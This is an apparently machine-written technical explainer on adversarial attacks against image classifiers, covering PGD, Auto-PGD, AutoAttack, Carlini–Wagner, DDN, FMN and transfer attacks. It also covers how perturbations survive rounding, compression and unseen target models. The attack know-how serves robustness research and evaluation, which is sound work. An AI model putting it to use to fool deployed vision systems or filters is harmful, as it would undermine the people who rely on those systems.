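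Attacks usually turn one of the objectives into a constraint. A fixed-bound attack limits the size and makes the error as bad as possible:

minimise margin(x + δ), over all δ such that ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε and x + δ lies in [0, 1]^d

A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, and d*(x) is the size of that perturbation. Solving the fixed-bound problem exactly would show only whether d*(x) is above or below the chosen ε.

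The fixed-bound problem is easier than the minimum-norm problem, as Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) explain in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*. Its constraints apply only to δ, so if a step violates them, a quick calculation can move δ back to a permitted value. In the minimum-norm problem, one constraint applies to the model's prediction. No quick calculation gives the nearest input that the model misclassifies, because finding that input is the minimum-norm problem itself.

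Most attacks of both kinds follow gradients. A forward pass through the model computes the scores, and a backward pass computes the gradient. Each pass counts as one query, so a typical step uses two queries.

### The fast gradient sign method and PGD

The simplest fixed-bound attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced for l_∞ bounds. It takes one step:

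x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

Here g is the gradient of a loss, a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse. The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that softmax assigns to the correct class. The attack moves every coordinate by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss, then clips the result to the range from 0 to 1.

This is the sign step that was optimal for a linear classifier. On a neural network it can fail badly, because the gradient at x may be a poor guide to the rest of the ball. Suppose an input has two coordinates, both equal to 0.5, and the margin is

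0.48 − δ_1 − 0.15δ_2 + δ_1δ_2

Near x, raising either coordinate lowers the margin. With ε = 0.4, FGSM therefore raises both by 0.4, but the last term adds 0.16, leaving the margin at 0.18. The perturbation (0.4, −0.4) would have lowered it to −0.02. Once the first coordinate has risen by more than 0.15, lowering the second reduces the margin, but the gradient at x does not reflect this.

Trying other values of ε would not help, since the margin stays above 0.15 as long as the two coordinates rise together. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes more generally that tuning ε in FGSM explores only the direction given by the signs, so it can miss the smallest perturbation. Carlini and Wagner note that FGSM was designed to be fast rather than to find minimal perturbations.

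Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the l_∞ version as

x_(t+1) = Π(x_t + α · sign(g_t))

where α is the step size, g_t is the gradient at x_t, and Π is the projection, which moves a point that has left the permitted region to the nearest point inside it. In the example above, with α = 0.1, PGD raises both coordinates for two steps and then reverses the second. After four steps δ is (0.4, 0). The projection holds the first coordinate there while the second continues down, and at the eighth step δ reaches (0.4, −0.4) and the model errs.

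Under an l_∞ bound, the projection treats each coordinate separately. If a pixel's original value is 0.02 and ε is 0.031, the projection keeps it between 0 and 0.051. Under an l_2 bound, the attack steps along the gradient itself instead of its signs. If δ becomes longer than ε, the attack multiplies it by ε/‖δ‖_2 and then clips the pixels to the valid range, which never lengthens δ. An l_0 projection keeps the k largest changes and sets the others to zero. The l_1 projection needs its own short algorithm, and a good one must account for the valid pixel range, because that range excludes much of the l_1 ball.

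PGD climbs to a local maximum of the loss, and a different starting point may lead to a higher one. Researchers therefore often run it several times from random points in the ball and count a success if any run finds an error. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended far apart, with nearly perpendicular perturbations, but their final losses were nearly equal and included no extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher losses than PGD.

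The conjecture has held up only roughly. The reported robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network was 47.04%. Croce and Hein lowered the estimate to 44.75% by choosing step sizes better while keeping the same loss, and to 44.28% with another loss. Random restarts had not revealed either weakness in the earlier attack because every restart shares the same step size and loss.

### Auto-PGD and the step size

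If a fixed step size is too small, the attack may not get far enough. For example, ten steps of ε/100 cover only a tenth of the distance from x to the edge of an l_∞ ball. If the step size is too large, the attack jumps back and forth across the best point, because a sign step moves a coordinate by α or not at all, unless the projection shortens the move.

More steps do not necessarily make up for a bad step size. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps on robust MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, with seven step sizes from ε/100 to 2ε. The loss usually stopped rising after a few steps, and it never got as high as it did with their own attack, Auto-PGD. They conclude that the number of steps is a misleading measure of an attack's strength.

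Auto-PGD starts with large steps and makes them smaller when progress stalls. The first step size is 2ε, the full width of an l_∞ ball. Each move combines three quarters of the new step with one quarter of the previous move, which stops the attack from changing direction too abruptly. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
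- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the best loss has not improved since then.

After halving the step size, the attack returns to the best point it has found and continues from there. Smaller steps make the search more local, so it should start from the most promising point.

In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack explores with its largest step size for more than a fifth of the run before it can reduce it, and later checks its progress more often. If it halves the step size at every checkpoint, the final step size is ε/128. The checkpoints are fractions of the total length, so a longer run also explores for longer. In Croce and Hein's tests, runs with more steps raised the loss more slowly at first but reached a higher final loss.

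With Auto-PGD, the user has to choose only the number of steps. Using cross-entropy loss, it did better than the best of six PGD variants on 32 of 43 models. Most of the exceptions were models with uninformative gradients, on which PGD did best with a constant step of 2ε.

### The loss, and the four attacks in AutoAttack

Even with good step sizes, an attack may be maximizing an unsuitable loss. The gradient of cross-entropy is a weighted sum of the gradients of the logits, with weight p_y − 1 on the correct class y and p_i on each wrong class i, where p_i is the probability the model assigns to class i. When the model assigns the correct class a probability near 1, all of these weights are close to zero.

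PGD uses only the signs or direction of the gradient, so a small gradient does not weaken it, but a zero gradient gives it no direction to move in. If the correct logit leads every other by 120, the wrong classes have probabilities of about 10^−52 or less, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, and the gradient becomes exactly zero. On one CIFAR-10 network, Croce and Hein found that almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD hardly worked. Dividing the logits by a constant, which does not change the model's decisions, made the same attack far more effective.

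Using the negative of the margin as the loss avoids the problem in most cases, since its gradient does not contain these vanishing weights. It still depends on the scale of the logits, however, so an extreme rescaling could defeat it too. Croce and Hein removed this dependence with the difference of logits ratio (DLR). For a correctly classified input whose logits in descending order are z_1, z_2, z_3 and so on, it is

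DLR = −(z_1 − z_2) / (z_1 − z_3)

If the top three logits are 9, 7 and 3, the DLR is −1/3, and multiplying all the logits by a thousand doesn't change it. It rises to zero as the second-largest logit approaches the largest. A targeted version changes the numerator to the correct class's logit minus that of a chosen wrong class, and replaces the third logit in the denominator with the average of the third and fourth.

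AutoAttack, the standard test on the RobustBench leaderboard, combines two versions of Auto-PGD with two attacks of other kinds:

| Attack | Information used | What it looks for | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | Gradients | Any wrong label within ε | 1 run of 100 steps |
| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | Gradients | Each of nine wrong labels within ε | 9 runs of 100 steps |
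| Targeted FAB | Gradients | The smallest perturbation, guided by each of nine wrong labels | 9 runs of 100 steps |
| Square Attack | Scores only | Any wrong label within ε, by random search | 1 run of 5,000 queries |

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The nine targets are the wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image, which on CIFAR-10 means every wrong class. Trying them separately helps because, as in the linear case, the class with the second-highest score may not be the nearest. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes) and ImageNet, the targeted version of Auto-PGD with DLR gave lower robust accuracy than the untargeted version with five restarts in 35 of 36 comparisons. On MNIST, the untargeted version usually did better.

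Square Attack uses no gradients, so it can find errors that gradient-based attacks may miss when a model's gradients are zero or misleading.

The number of queries depends on the model, because AutoAttack runs its four attacks in sequence and doesn't need to run the rest on an image once one succeeds. In tests by Scionis and colleagues, it ranged from 183 queries per image for a model with no robustness at the chosen bound to 7,566 for a model with a robust accuracy of 77.1%. Those queries give an estimate at only one value of ε.

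### Carlini and Wagner's penalty method

Minimum-norm attacks have to enforce an error, and the oldest approach is to replace that requirement with a penalty. Szegedy and colleagues did this in 2013, adding the perturbation's size to a cross-entropy loss. Carlini and Wagner kept the idea but changed the loss. Their l_2 attack chooses a target class t and minimises

‖δ‖_2² + c · f(x + δ)

where f is the amount by which the highest score among the other classes exceeds the score of t, or zero if t is ahead. The first term keeps the perturbation small, and the second rewards progress towards the wrong label. The constant c sets the balance between them.

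A simple case shows why c is hard to choose. Suppose f starts at m and falls at a steady rate r as the perturbation grows in the best direction, so the boundary is at distance m/r. Before the boundary, the objective for a perturbation of size s is s² + c(m − rs), which is lowest at s = cr/2. The attack fails if c is less than 2m/r², because this point is then short of the boundary. For larger c, the objective is lowest exactly on the boundary.

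With m = 2 and r = 4, the boundary is at a perturbation size of 0.5, and c must be at least 0.25 to reach it. At c = 0.1, the attack converges to a size of 0.2, where the model still classifies the image correctly. The threshold depends on m and r, so it differs between images and models. Rony and colleagues found that the best c for MNIST images ranged from 2^−11 to 2^5, a factor of about 65,000, and was often higher for networks trained on attacked images. These networks usually have smaller gradients, so r is smaller and the required c is larger.

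In this linear case, any c above the threshold works equally well. On a real network, if c is too large, the first steps depend almost entirely on f and very little on the perturbation's size, so the attack may cross the boundary far from its nearest point and get stuck there. Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest c that produces an error. In their MNIST tests, the resulting perturbation was within 5% of the size found with the best c for 70% of images, and within 30% for 98%.

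Finding c takes a lot of computation because each candidate value needs a complete run. When Carlini and Wagner compared versions of their method, they used 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 steps each, a total of 200,000 steps for one image and one target. With fewer rounds the attack may end up with a poor c, and with fewer steps it may stop before it has minimised the objective.

They also tested seven versions of f, and the best produced perturbations about a third the size of the worst. Cross-entropy did badly because its gradient grew from an average of about 2^−20 near the original image to 2^−1 at the closest adversarial example, a roughly half-million-fold increase. A c large enough for the attack to make progress near the original image is therefore far too large near the boundary. The difference between logits changes almost linearly along the same path, so one value of c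 can work throughout.

The pixels must also stay between 0 and 1. Clipping them after every step can disturb optimisers that carry momentum from earlier steps, so Carlini and Wagner instead search over a new variable w, with

x_i + δ_i = ½(tanh(w_i) + 1)

The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so every value of w gives a valid pixel, and any optimiser can search over w without constraints. A w of 0 gives a mid-grey pixel of 0.5, and a w of 2 gives 0.98. In practice, the change of variables mattered less than the choice of loss function f. With the best f and random target classes, the average l_2 size of the perturbation was 3.47 with the change of variables and 3.41 with clipping after each step.

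Adding ‖δ‖_∞ to the objective works poorly because it penalises only the largest change. When the attack reduces that change, another becomes the largest, and the search alternates between them. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change above a threshold τ. Whenever all the changes are below τ, their attack lowers τ by 10% and continues from the current solution.

The l_0 attack runs the l_2 attack repeatedly, starting with all pixels free to change. After each successful run, it finds the pixel that contributed least to lowering f and fixes it at its original value. It stops when the l_2 attack fails. This leaves a small set of pixels that the procedure cannot reduce further, though a different set might be smaller.

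All three versions can also stop in a local minimum, as the comparison with exact distances showed. Carlini and Wagner suggest starting from several random points within the smallest distance found so far, though random starts helped little in that comparison.

### Adjusting the radius during the search: DDN and FMN

Rony and colleagues avoid the constant c altogether. Their attack, Decoupled Direction and Norm (DDN), uses the gradient to choose the direction of the perturbation and a separate rule to choose its l_2 size. Each iteration works as follows:

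1. Take a step of fixed length α along the gradient of the cross-entropy loss.
2. If the current input already fools the model, multiply the radius ε by 1 − γ. If not, multiply it by 1 + γ.
3. Rescale the perturbation to have length exactly ε, and clip the pixels to the valid range.

DDN returns the smallest perturbation that caused an error during the run. Its ε is a working radius that the attack keeps changing, rather than one fixed by the threat model.

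Near the boundary, successes and failures alternate. A success multiplies the radius by 1 − γ and a failure by 1 + γ, so each pair multiplies it by 1 − γ², a decrease of 0.25% when γ = 0.05. The radius can also shrink quickly, since 14 successes in a row would more than halve it. One run can therefore do the search that takes the Carlini–Wagner attack many runs. On ImageNet, Rony and colleagues attacked 1,000 images in under 10 minutes, while the Carlini–Wagner attack took more than 35 hours.

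The step has the same length however small the gradient is, so changes in the scale of the cross-entropy loss do less harm than in a penalty method, although a gradient of exactly zero still gives no direction.

DDN works only for l_2. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (Pintor, Brendel and colleagues, 2021) extended the approach to l_0, l_1 and l_∞ with an attack called FMN. DDN always rescales the perturbation to the full radius, which hampers the search in other norms, especially those that favour sparse changes. FMN instead projects the perturbation onto the ball, which leaves it unchanged if it is already inside. FMN also uses the margin as its loss in place of cross-entropy.

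FMN needs no initial radius. Until it finds its first error, it sets ε to the current perturbation's size plus a first-order estimate of the remaining distance, which is the margin divided by the dual norm of its gradient. In the two-coordinate example, the first estimate is 0.48/1.15, or about 0.417, while the minimal distance is about 0.388. Once FMN has found an error, it multiplies ε by 1 − γ after each success, capping it at the smallest successful size so far. After each failure, it multiplies ε by 1 + γ. Both γ and the step size decrease during the run, which damps the oscillation around the boundary.

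FMN can still stop before it has followed the boundary to a nearby minimum if the step sizes fall too fast or the run is too short. Pintor and colleagues also report that FMN found slightly larger perturbations than the best competing attacks did on a few robust MNIST networks. They suggest that noisy gradients and flat regions around the original images hindered the first steps.

### Following the boundary, and sparse perturbations

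DDN and FMN cross the decision boundary repeatedly while they adjust the radius. Other attacks first find a point on the boundary, then move along the boundary towards x.

The Brendel–Bethge attack (BB) begins with an input that the model assigns to another class, such as a different photograph. It runs ten rounds of bisection on the line between this input and x to find a point close to the boundary. BB then uses gradients, which the Boundary Attack does not need, to estimate the boundary's local shape. At each step, it solves a small optimisation problem to find the move within a chosen radius that brings it closest to x.

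FAB, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack in AutoAttack, can start from x or from a random point nearby. It treats the decision boundary as flat near the current point, estimates the distance to it, and steps slightly past that estimate to make an error more likely. DeepFool uses a similar linear estimate but stops at the first misclassified point, while FAB keeps searching for one closer to x. Untargeted FAB needs gradients for every class at each step, which becomes impractical with 1,000 classes. The targeted version uses only the boundary between the correct class and one other class.

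These attacks need no penalty constant, but their steps take more computation, and their results can depend on the starting point. A poorly chosen limit on the step size also worsens their results. Pintor and colleagues compared using the best of several settings for each image with using one setting for all images. On one CIFAR-10 network, switching to a single setting raised the median l_0 perturbation size from 8 to 28 for BB, but only from 8 to 11 for FMN.

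Gradient methods cannot minimise the l_0 size of a perturbation directly. This size is the number of changed coordinates, which stays the same as a change shrinks until the change reaches exactly zero, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The minimum-norm attack σ-zero replaces the count with a smooth approximation that has a useful gradient, and it sets very small changes back to zero as it runs. It also normalises the gradient and adapts its step size. Cinà and colleagues ranked it first among the l_0 attacks they tested.

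### Converting one kind of attack into the other

The size of the perturbation found by a minimum-norm attack can be compared with any bound ε to see whether the attack succeeds within it, without running the attack again. Estimating the minimum size with a fixed-bound attack requires repeated runs at different values of ε.

Cinà and colleagues run the fixed-bound attack at an initial ε (1/255 for l_∞). They double ε after a failure or halve it after a success until they have one value at which the attack fails and another at which it succeeds. They then repeatedly test the midpoint and keep the half of the range where the attack fails at the lower end and succeeds at the upper end.

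Suppose the minimal l_∞ distance is 7.3/255 and the attack always succeeds when an error exists within the bound. It fails at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255 and succeeds at 8/255. Six more runs bisect the interval between 4/255 and 8/255, narrowing it from four grey levels to a sixteenth of one. The total is ten runs, the number Cinà and colleagues use. They allow 2,000 queries per image, so each run gets about 200, enough for 100 ordinary steps. A single run at one bound could use all 2,000 queries and take 1,000 steps. Bisection therefore needs ten times as many queries, or each run gets only a tenth of the steps.

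Restarts make this trade-off worse. One software library's version of Auto-PGD made five random starts at each ε, while the original code made one. The library's version used up its queries before trying the smaller bounds, so it returned much larger perturbations.

The search also depends on each failed run meaning that no error exists within the perturbation size tested. Suppose the minimal distance is 5/255, but a run at 6/255 misses the error. The search then rules out everything below 6/255, and later runs cannot correct the mistake, so the final upper bound is looser than it should be.

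APGD_min, which Scionis and colleagues introduced in 2026, searches for the radius within a single run of Auto-PGD. Like FMN, it starts from the first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary. After a success, it shrinks the radius towards the size of the best perturbation so far, and after a failure, it expands it. These adjustments get smaller as the run proceeds.

APGD_min changes its step size in proportion to the radius. It still halves the step size at Auto-PGD's checkpoints, but it then returns to the best adversarial example found, whereas Auto-PGD returns to the point with the highest loss. The l_1 version drops the momentum, changes only some of the coordinates at each step, and projects exactly onto the part of the ball inside the box. APGD_min carries its best perturbation forward as the radius changes, while bisection starts a new run at each ε.

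Restarting an attack eventually improves results more than continuing it for further steps. Scionis and colleagues built combinations of attacks by repeatedly adding queries where they improved results most per query. With 12,000 queries per image under an l_∞ bound, the procedure allocated 700 each to the first runs of APGD_min with cross-entropy and with DLR, although it could have allocated 1,000 to each. It used another 6,000 to restart them from random points.

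Restarts cannot make up for uninformative gradients, because every new run follows the same kind of gradient. All the attacks in that collection depend on gradients, and Scionis and colleagues warn that the collection does not faithfully evaluate models that obscure their gradients or contain components without usable gradients.

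## What an attacker gives up by keeping the perturbation small

A perfect minimum-norm attack returns an input on the decision boundary, where two classes tie. Real attacks stop just past it, so the wrong class scores only slightly higher than the correct one. The correct class's margin might be 5 on the original photograph and −0.001 on the perturbed one. Any later change to the image or the model that raises this margin by more than 0.001 undoes the attack.

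This can matter a great deal to an attacker who has to deliver the image as a file, perhaps to a model they have never seen. It does not matter to a researcher measuring d*(x), because the researcher runs the model on the exact numbers the attack produced.

### Rounding and compression

Most attacks treat pixel values as continuous, but an 8-bit image file stores only whole grey levels. Rounding to these levels therefore erases any change smaller than half a level.

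Many minimal perturbations are so small that rounding the image to 8-bit values can erase them. Carlini and Wagner fooled Inception v3 with untargeted perturbations whose l_2 size averaged 0.32. The network's inputs have 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 coordinates, so a perturbation of that size, spread evenly, changes each coordinate by about a sixth of a grey level, and rounding would erase it. An 8-bit image at that distance from the original can differ from it in at most about 6,700 of these coordinates.

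Rounding disrupts larger perturbations much less. Suppose a linear classifier has 3,072 equal weights, and a perturbation moves the coordinates by varying amounts that average eight grey levels, all in the harmful direction. The rounding errors then behave like random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.29 levels per coordinate. Most of them cancel, so their combined effect on the margin is typically less than a thousandth of the perturbation's. Making the perturbation 0.2% larger than needed to reach the boundary would offset a combined rounding error of three standard deviations.

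Carlini and Wagner saw the same contrast in practice. Rounding rarely affected the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.1, but they could not ignore it for their own, much smaller perturbations. They rounded the finished image and, if it no longer worked, searched for a nearby one that did by changing one pixel value at a time. This search never failed, and all their reported success rates are for rounded images.

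Rounding during the attack produces smaller perturbations than rounding only at the end. *Walking on the Edge* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) introduced an attack that quickly reaches the boundary and then moves along it to reduce the l_2 size. After 100 steps on ImageNet images, the average size was 1.43 with rounding only at the end and 0.32 with rounding after every step, because later steps could correct the rounding errors. Adjusting each step's length to allow for rounding reduced the size to 0.28. All three versions fooled the network on essentially every image, so handling rounding poorly made the perturbations larger but didn't make them fail.

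JPEG compression can alter an image more than rounding its pixel values does. It divides the image into blocks, converts each block into frequency components and rounds those components, usually most coarsely for fine detail. This can shift pixel values by several grey levels, so a perturbation that leaves the wrong class only barely ahead may no longer fool the classifier after compression.

Coarser rounding does not always help the defender. *Defensive Quantization* (2019) used 128 CIFAR-10 images and perturbed copies of them to study networks that round their internal values to a few bits. Rounding brought the internal values for each image and its copy closer together only when ε was small. When ε was larger, the network's layers amplified the perturbation until rounding pushed the values further apart.

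### Asking for a larger lead: the parameter κ

An attacker can build in a reserve by requiring the wrong class to win clearly. In the Carlini–Wagner attack, which minimises the perturbation's size plus a penalty c · f, the parameter κ (kappa) sets this requirement. For a target class t, the full form of f is

f(x + δ) = max(max z_i − z_t, −κ), where the inner maximum is over all classes i other than t

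With κ = 0, the attack cannot lower f any further once the target class's logit equals the highest other logit. Raising κ to 20 lets f keep falling until the target's logit exceeds every other by 20. Softmax then gives the target class about 485 million times the probability of the runner-up.

The extra lead requires a larger perturbation. In the earlier linear example, where f started at m and fell at a rate r, reaching a lead of κ takes a perturbation of size

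(m + κ) / r

With m = 2 and r = 4, the perturbation size is 0.5 for κ = 0, 1.0 for κ = 2 and 2.0 for κ = 6. In this linear case, no further change smaller than κ/r can undo the attack, even one chosen for that purpose. Random changes can typically be much larger, by a factor of up to about √d, before they undo it.

Values of κ can't be compared across models, because κ is a difference between logits and so depends on their scale. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits added up to an average of 5.8 on one ordinary network and 482 on a network trained with defensive distillation, a defence they were testing. A κ of 20 is therefore large for the first network and small for the second.

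### How κ affected success on a second model

A perturbation computed on a substitute model, or surrogate, often transfers, meaning that it also fools the target, as in the PDF experiment. Carlini and Wagner suspected that perturbations causing a stronger misclassification on the surrogate would transfer more often.

Carlini and Wagner trained two networks of the same design on MNIST, each on half of the training data, and attacked one of them with values of the confidence parameter κ from 0 to 40. The rate at which the resulting adversarial examples also fooled the other network rose roughly linearly as κ went from 0 to 20, then levelled off near 100%.

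They then repeated the experiment with a distilled network as the target. Defensive distillation trains a network on the softened class probabilities of another network, and earlier attacks had almost always failed against it. The perturbations still transferred, but success reached 100% only at κ = 40, twice the value needed without distillation. Distillation hindered attackers much less when they had full access to the network. For random target classes on MNIST, the average l_2 size of the perturbations was 1.76 on the ordinary network and 2.2 on the distilled one.

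These conditions favoured transfer because the networks were small, the task was simple and the surrogate was almost identical to the target. To test a defence, Carlini and colleagues recommend choosing a surrogate as similar as possible to the defended model and using perturbed inputs that the surrogate misclassifies with high confidence. Attacking several surrogates at once makes transfer even more likely.

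A linear approximation shows why similarity matters. Suppose the attacker takes an l_2 step in the best direction for the surrogate, and let θ be the angle between that direction and the best one for the target. Only the part of the step that lies along the target's best direction lowers the target's margin, so the size needed to fool the target is about

d*(x) / cos θ

where d*(x) is the target's own minimal distance. If cos θ is 0.2, the attacker needs a perturbation five times the target's minimum. The surrogate's lead does not appear in this formula. Raising κ helps because it moves the input further in a partly useful direction, and a better direction would reduce the distance required.

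### Larger bounds against ordinary and robust ImageNet models

In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) measured how much a larger bound helps an attacker without full access to the model. They tested two ResNet-50 image classifiers, one trained normally and one trained on images perturbed by an attack (adversarial training). They ran 13 black-box attacks on 5,000 ImageNet images, first with an l_∞ bound of 4/255 and then with larger bounds. An attack succeeded if it changed the model's prediction.

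The table gives success rates in percent for five of the attacks. All five used surrogates with ordinary training.

| Attack | Method | Ordinary model: 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | Adversarially trained model: 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAP | One perturbation for all images | 8.9 | 25.7 | 70.8 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 9.9 |
| TI-FGSM | Repeated sign steps with smoothed gradients | 43.6 | 66.4 | 83.5 | 2.3 | 4.7 | 15.6 |
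| MI-FGSM | Repeated sign steps with momentum | 57.8 | 77.3 | 88.8 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 10.5 |
| BASES | Ten surrogates, reweighted after queries to the target | 81.1 | 96.1 | 99.6 | 2.8 | 5.1 | 13.8 |
| TREMBA | Queries to the target, guided by a generator trained on four surrogates | 89.6 | 99.5 | 99.8 | 3.6 | 9.5 | 32.7 |

On the ordinary model, a larger bound helped the weaker attacks most. UAP's success rate rose about eightfold between 4/255 and 16/255, while TREMBA's was already too high to rise much. At 16/255, the better attacks have success rates so close to 100% that it is hard to compare them.

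Against the adversarially trained model, success rates rose severalfold, but from near zero. Of the 11 attacks that used surrogates, only TREMBA succeeded on more than 16% of images at 16/255. With full access to the same model, AutoAttack succeeded on 43.8% at 4/255. A fourfold increase in the bound therefore did not make up for the other attackers' lack of full access.

Extra computation helped even less. At 16/255, five times as many steps raised MI-FGSM's success on the robust model from 10.5% to 12.7%. At the same bound, doubling TREMBA's queries raised its success from 32.7% to 37.8%, still below AutoAttack's rate at 4/255. Square Attack, which uses no surrogate, succeeded on 16.1% of images at 4/255 with up to 1,000 queries for the target's scores, a higher rate than BASES reached at 16/255.

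The choice of surrogate could also matter more than the bound. Djilani and colleagues tested GHOST, a transfer attack that randomly varies its surrogate at each step, on Swin-L, one of the most robust models available to them. With an ordinary surrogate, GHOST's success rate rose from 0.5% at 4/255 to 3.6% at 16/255. With an adversarially trained surrogate, it reached 8.2% at 4/255. But the same change of surrogate lowered the success rate of attacks on the ordinary ResNet-50 by an average of 35 percentage points.

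Djilani and colleagues also compared gradients on 1,000 images and found that the gradients of robust targets are closer in direction to those of robust surrogates than to those of ordinary surrogates. This fits the linear formula, in which a smaller angle between the gradients reduces the perturbation size needed.

### Other evidence on transfer and size

*RobustBlack* mostly used neural networks to attack other neural networks. *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026) transferred perturbations from neural networks to classifiers that use hand-designed features, which summarise the directions of edges in an image. At an l_∞ bound of 4/255, accuracy fell by between 16.6% and 59.1% of its original value, depending on the classifier and settings. Under the fast gradient sign method, doubling the bound to 8/255 lowered accuracy by a further 11 to 18 percentage points,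 with the most sensitive classifier falling from 31% to 13%. Under PGD, doubling the bound lowered accuracy by a further 7 to 17 points.

The effect of perturbation size can be much weaker. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) tested medical-imaging models with perturbation bounds from 2/255 to 32/255. The average success rate of black-box attacks stayed between 75.5% and 79.0% on convolutional networks and between 91.4% and 92.8% on vision transformers. The study concludes that attack success and perturbation size are largely separate properties.

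That conclusion is hard to apply to attacks in general. Even with full access, average success on the convolutional networks remained at about 94% when the bound reached 32/255, an eighth of the pixel range. Success should normally approach 100% as the bound grows, so the attacks may not have used the larger bound effectively.

Better methods can achieve the same transfer with smaller perturbations. *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) computed perturbations on a ResNet-50 at bounds from 4/255 to 14/255, using MI-FGSM and a version of it that favours similar values at neighbouring pixels. At 8/255, 10/255 and 12/255, the modified version transferred better than plain MI-FGSM did with a bound 2/255 larger.

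*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) describes DRAP, an attack that builds in a different kind of reserve from κ. In most steps, DRAP finds a small further change to the perturbation that would most weaken the attack on the current surrogate, then adjusts the perturbation to work despite that change. It does this across 200 surrogates, with 40 training snapshots from each of five network designs.

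The experiments used 1,000 ImageNet-type images and 31 target models, with an l_∞ bound of 4/255 for untargeted attacks. Repeated sign steps on the five original networks succeeded on an average of 40.4% of images against ordinary convolutional targets and 13.1% against ordinary transformer-type targets. At the same bound, DRAP succeeded on 80.3% and 42.6%, respectively.

Transfer research still often uses larger bounds. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark, uses 16/255, following common practice, and the DRAP experiments use it for targeted attacks. Such a bound can make even a difficult setting easy. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), one untargeted transfer attack at 16/255 reached 100% success against every tested configuration of a defence that cleans images before classifying them. The study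 calls this bound highly permissive and does not use the result as its main evidence of transfer.

### Which size to choose

The smallest perturbation that causes an error is the right measure of a known model's robustness because it depends only on the model, the input and the norm. A perturbation enlarged to leave a margin also reflects what the attacker did not know. An attack's poor transfer is weak evidence that the smallest perturbation is large. On the adversarially trained ResNet-50, transferred MI-FGSM examples succeeded on 1.5% of images at 4/255, but AutoAttack showed that at least 43.8% had a misclassified point within that distance.

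White-box results also only partly predict how well a model will resist transfer attacks. Djilani and colleagues tested a model that combines a robust network with an ordinary one, and it ranked second of nine against AutoAttack. At 4/255, however, MI-FGSM succeeded on 2.0% of images against this model and on 1.7% against the much less robust ResNet-50. They suggest that the ordinary network makes the combined model vulnerable to perturbations from ordinary surrogates.

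An attacker with full access can run the model to check that a perturbation works, so making it larger than necessary helps only if something will alter the image before it reaches the model. An attacker without access may get only one attempt, with no chance to check it first. If the only limit is a fixed ε, that attacker has no reason to use less than the full amount. If a person or filter is also more likely to notice larger changes, the best size depends on the target.

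Suppose nobody notices a perturbation of 4/255, and a perturbation of 16/255 fails whenever someone notices it. Based on the MI-FGSM figures, the larger perturbation works more often against the ordinary ResNet-50 if its chance of detection is below about 35%. Against the adversarially trained ResNet-50, that threshold rises to about 85% because the smaller perturbation so rarely works.

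## Measuring accuracy across all perturbation sizes

A model's robust accuracy at 8/255 gives only a lower bound on its robust accuracy at 4/255 and an upper bound at 12/255. A robustness curve plots robust accuracy at every value of ε. Cinà and colleagues call it a "security evaluation curve", and Scionis and colleagues call it a "robustness–perturbation curve".

### The curve and the area under it

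For a set of N images, the curve is a step function. It starts at the clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images that the model classifies correctly, at ε = 0. It falls by 1/N each time ε reaches another image's minimal distance, and it reaches zero at the largest of these distances. The curve drops to 50% at the median minimal distance.

Researchers usually have to draw the accuracy curve from the distances an attack found. These are never smaller than the true minimum distances, so the curve lies on or above the true one at every ε. Adding attacks or queries can lower this curve but never raise it.

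The area under the curve condenses it into one number. An image with minimal distance d counts as correct for every ε below d, so it adds a strip of height 1/N and length d to the area. Adding up the strips gives

area = (1/N) × (d*(x_1) + … + d*(x_N))

The area under the curve of accuracy against perturbation size equals the mean minimal distance, where an image that the model misclassifies from the start counts as 0. A smaller area means a stronger attack if the model stays the same. When different models are compared under the same attack, a larger area means a more robust model, provided the attack finds distances close to the true minimal distances.

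Two different models can have the same area under the robust accuracy curve. Suppose one model classifies every image correctly, and each image has a minimal distance of 5/255. Another misclassifies half the images without any perturbation, but the rest have minimal distances of 10/255. Both areas are 5/255. At ε = 4/255, the first model has a robust accuracy of 100% and the second 50%, while at 8/255 the first has 0% and the second still has 50%. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating the Evaluators* against comparing areas across models, because the area depends partly on clean accuracy.

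### Two attacks on five images

The next table gives the distances that two attacks found on the same model and the same five images, in units of 1/255.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 14 |
| Attack B | 0 | 5 | 6 | 12 | 20 |

The model misclassifies image 1 without any perturbation, so its clean accuracy is 80%. At ε = 8, both attacks fail on images 4 and 5, so robust accuracy is 40% under each attack. Both attacks also have a median distance of 6. They are therefore equally strong by either of these common measures.

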